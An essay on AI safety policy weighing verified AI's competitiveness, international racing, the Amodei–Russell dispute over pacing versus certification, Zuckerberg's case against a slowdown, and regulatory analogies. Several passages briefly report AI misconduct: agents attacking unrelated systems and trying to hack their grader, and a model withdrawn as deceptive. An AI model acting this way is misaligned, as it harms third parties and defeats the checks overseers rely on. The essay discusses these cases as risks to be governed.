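*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* holds that systems with guarantees can stay competitive. This is plausible for tasks that people can specify and model well enough for a gatekeeper, because the network behind it can be as large and opaque as a competitor's. The more of a company's work consists of such tasks, the better it could compete.

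Suppose a company's work costs 1 unit when people do all of it, and AI can do any task at a tenth of the cost. If the company uses only verified AI, which can do a share *s* of the work, its total cost is

$$(1-s) + \frac{s}{10}$$

A company that uses unverified AI for everything pays 0.1. A rival that uses only verified AI pays 0.82 if that AI can do 20% of the work. Even if it can do 80%, the rival pays 0.28, nearly three times as much as the first company. The rival could compete on price only if verified AI could do almost all of the work.

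Nobody has measured *s*. It is probably high in chip design and control software, where engineers already write detailed requirements, and low in management, advertising and most kinds of writing.

A company could compete much more easily if it needed assurance only for high-stakes uses. Aviation already applies its strictest rules to the most critical software. A power company could put a verified gatekeeper in its control room and an ordinary chatbot in its marketing department, and lose very little.

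This answer works well when the danger comes from the task, but less well for loss of control, because a model given a harmless task can still do something dangerous. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. No list of high-stakes uses would have covered this. A rule against loss of control would have to depend on what a model can do and what it can access, so it would apply to the most capable models, which are also the ones companies most want to sell.

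### Waiting while others go ahead

Within one country, a law can largely solve the problem of being overtaken by making every company wait. The problem is much harder to solve between countries. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms, and that democracies should not waste their advantage in computing power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

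Winning the race isn't worth any risk, though. Suppose two countries each build a system with a 10% chance of a loss of control that would be disastrous for both. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

If one country waits, the chance falls to 10%, even though the other goes ahead. Racing reduces the total risk only if it makes the rival's system less dangerous. Amodei thinks it can, because carefully built AI is among the best defences against carelessly built AI, and a leading company can pull others towards better practices. A government may also fear how a rival would use AI that the rival *could* control. These arguments are serious, but they need evidence too. A company can't show that building its model lowers the total risk if it can't estimate the risk from that model.

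Russell sees the AI race as part of the danger and has warned that it could end in human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

### The dispute of September 2026

Some industry leaders had begun to say much the same. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki on 6 September as saying he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A few days later, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei published his call to "pace the frontier" on 12 September and mentions a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers.

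Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that these limits would not halt progress. He hoped coordination would let developers take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

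InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Russell's reply in the Guardian, says he rejected a comparison with Formula 1's safety car, which slows the drivers in dangerous conditions without stopping the race. He argued that a new aircraft can enter service only once it has passed every test and been certified, even if that takes more than a year. He likened pacing to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping that this left enough time to finish the tests.

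Russell is right that extra time isn't itself evidence that a system is safe. If developers spend two more years on safety and still can't say how likely a disaster is, a regulator has no more grounds to certify the system than before. Amodei answers that the time would be useful now, though it wouldn't have been in 2023, because current models are capable enough for researchers to study what goes wrong. That is a reason to expect better evidence, but Russell wants to see the evidence before the system is released.

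Russell's comparison with aircraft leaves out how predictable their delays are. Wilder (2026), in *Dassault Falcon 10X service entry slips from 2027 to 2029*, reported that Dassault's chief executive blamed the two-year delay to the company's new business jet on stricter rules introduced after the 737 MAX crashes. Dassault can plan for 2029 because it knows broadly what it has to demonstrate. An AI company told to prove that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in 100 million doesn't know which tests or analyses would be enough, so it might be delayed indefinitely.

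Stellar Moments also reports Russell saying that aircraft engines must run for 80,000 hours without failure to be certified. That would take nine years. The standard American endurance test lasts 150 hours, and engineers justify much of their remaining confidence in an engine by analysing parts whose behaviour they understand. The 150-hour figure supports Russell's argument better than his own figure does, because it shows how much testing this understanding can replace.

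Russell and Amodei disagree less than their exchange suggests. Russell noticed that Amodei also wants models above a certain level of ability to have safety certificates, which Russell considers equivalent to his own red lines. In June, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), Amodei had already proposed rules modelled on the FAA's, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block unsafe releases. In his November essay, he also proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

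A government that only blocks models found to be unsafe would allow a model that passes its tests. Under Russell's limit, the government would block that model too unless its maker could show that the remaining risk was low enough, which no frontier developer could do today. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, noted that Amodei himself admitted that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

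"So be it" means that a company's failure to meet a safety requirement is no reason to drop the requirement, but it doesn't make a safer design competitive. The principle is consistent for a single country, and regulators already apply it to aircraft. But it doesn't stop another country from going ahead, so Russell also needs an international agreement. He sees an opening for one in forthcoming talks between governments.

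### Zuckerberg's case for competition

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thought a coordinated slowdown was unnecessary. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his post of 15 September: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He also argued that companies face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), and said that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, by several months to make it safe.

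He is right about failures that customers notice, since people will abandon an agent that keeps booking the wrong flights. Muse and the model that OpenAI scrapped as deceptive also show that companies sometimes wait when no law requires it, though waiting for months is far easier than waiting for years.

But Hugging Face was not the customer of the agents that broke into it, and customers can't tell from experience whether a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $1 billion a year, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Competition works best at reducing frequent, visible failures, which ordinary testing can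 already find.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Amodei saying that companies use perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that AI could already provide. If so, they could get ten to twenty times as much value from existing models. Society would then lose less from a slowdown than the objection implies, although a company that slowed down could still lose customers to a rival that did not.

### A rule that changed cars and a rule that stopped a drug

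In 1970, the US Congress required car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% within five years. The big American manufacturers said they couldn't do it. Regulators granted delays, and the full limits didn't take effect until the early 1980s, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Honda met the original limits with a new engine that needed no converter, so the rule helped a small company compete with much larger ones. The rule applied to every new car sold in the country, including imports, so foreign manufacturers couldn't win American customers by ignoring it.

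Thalidomide was a contrasting case. In 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative in the United States, where the law required makers to show that a new drug was safe. The drug was already on sale in West Germany, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. She didn't know that it caused birth defects. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked thalidomide to birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it.

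The United States was far better off for having waited, even though other countries had overtaken it. The burden of proof doesn't always have such good results. Some useful heart drugs reached American patients years after they reached Europeans, and a rule that stopped advanced AI might also delay treatments for disease.

Some rules for AI would probably work like the emissions limits. For example, companies could redesign their agents to have less access to other computers, and an inspector could check the result. Russell's limit on losing control would, for now, keep general-purpose frontier models off the market, as the drug law did with thalidomide. Car makers in 1970 also had no compliant design, but they could test whether a new engine met the limits by measuring its exhaust.
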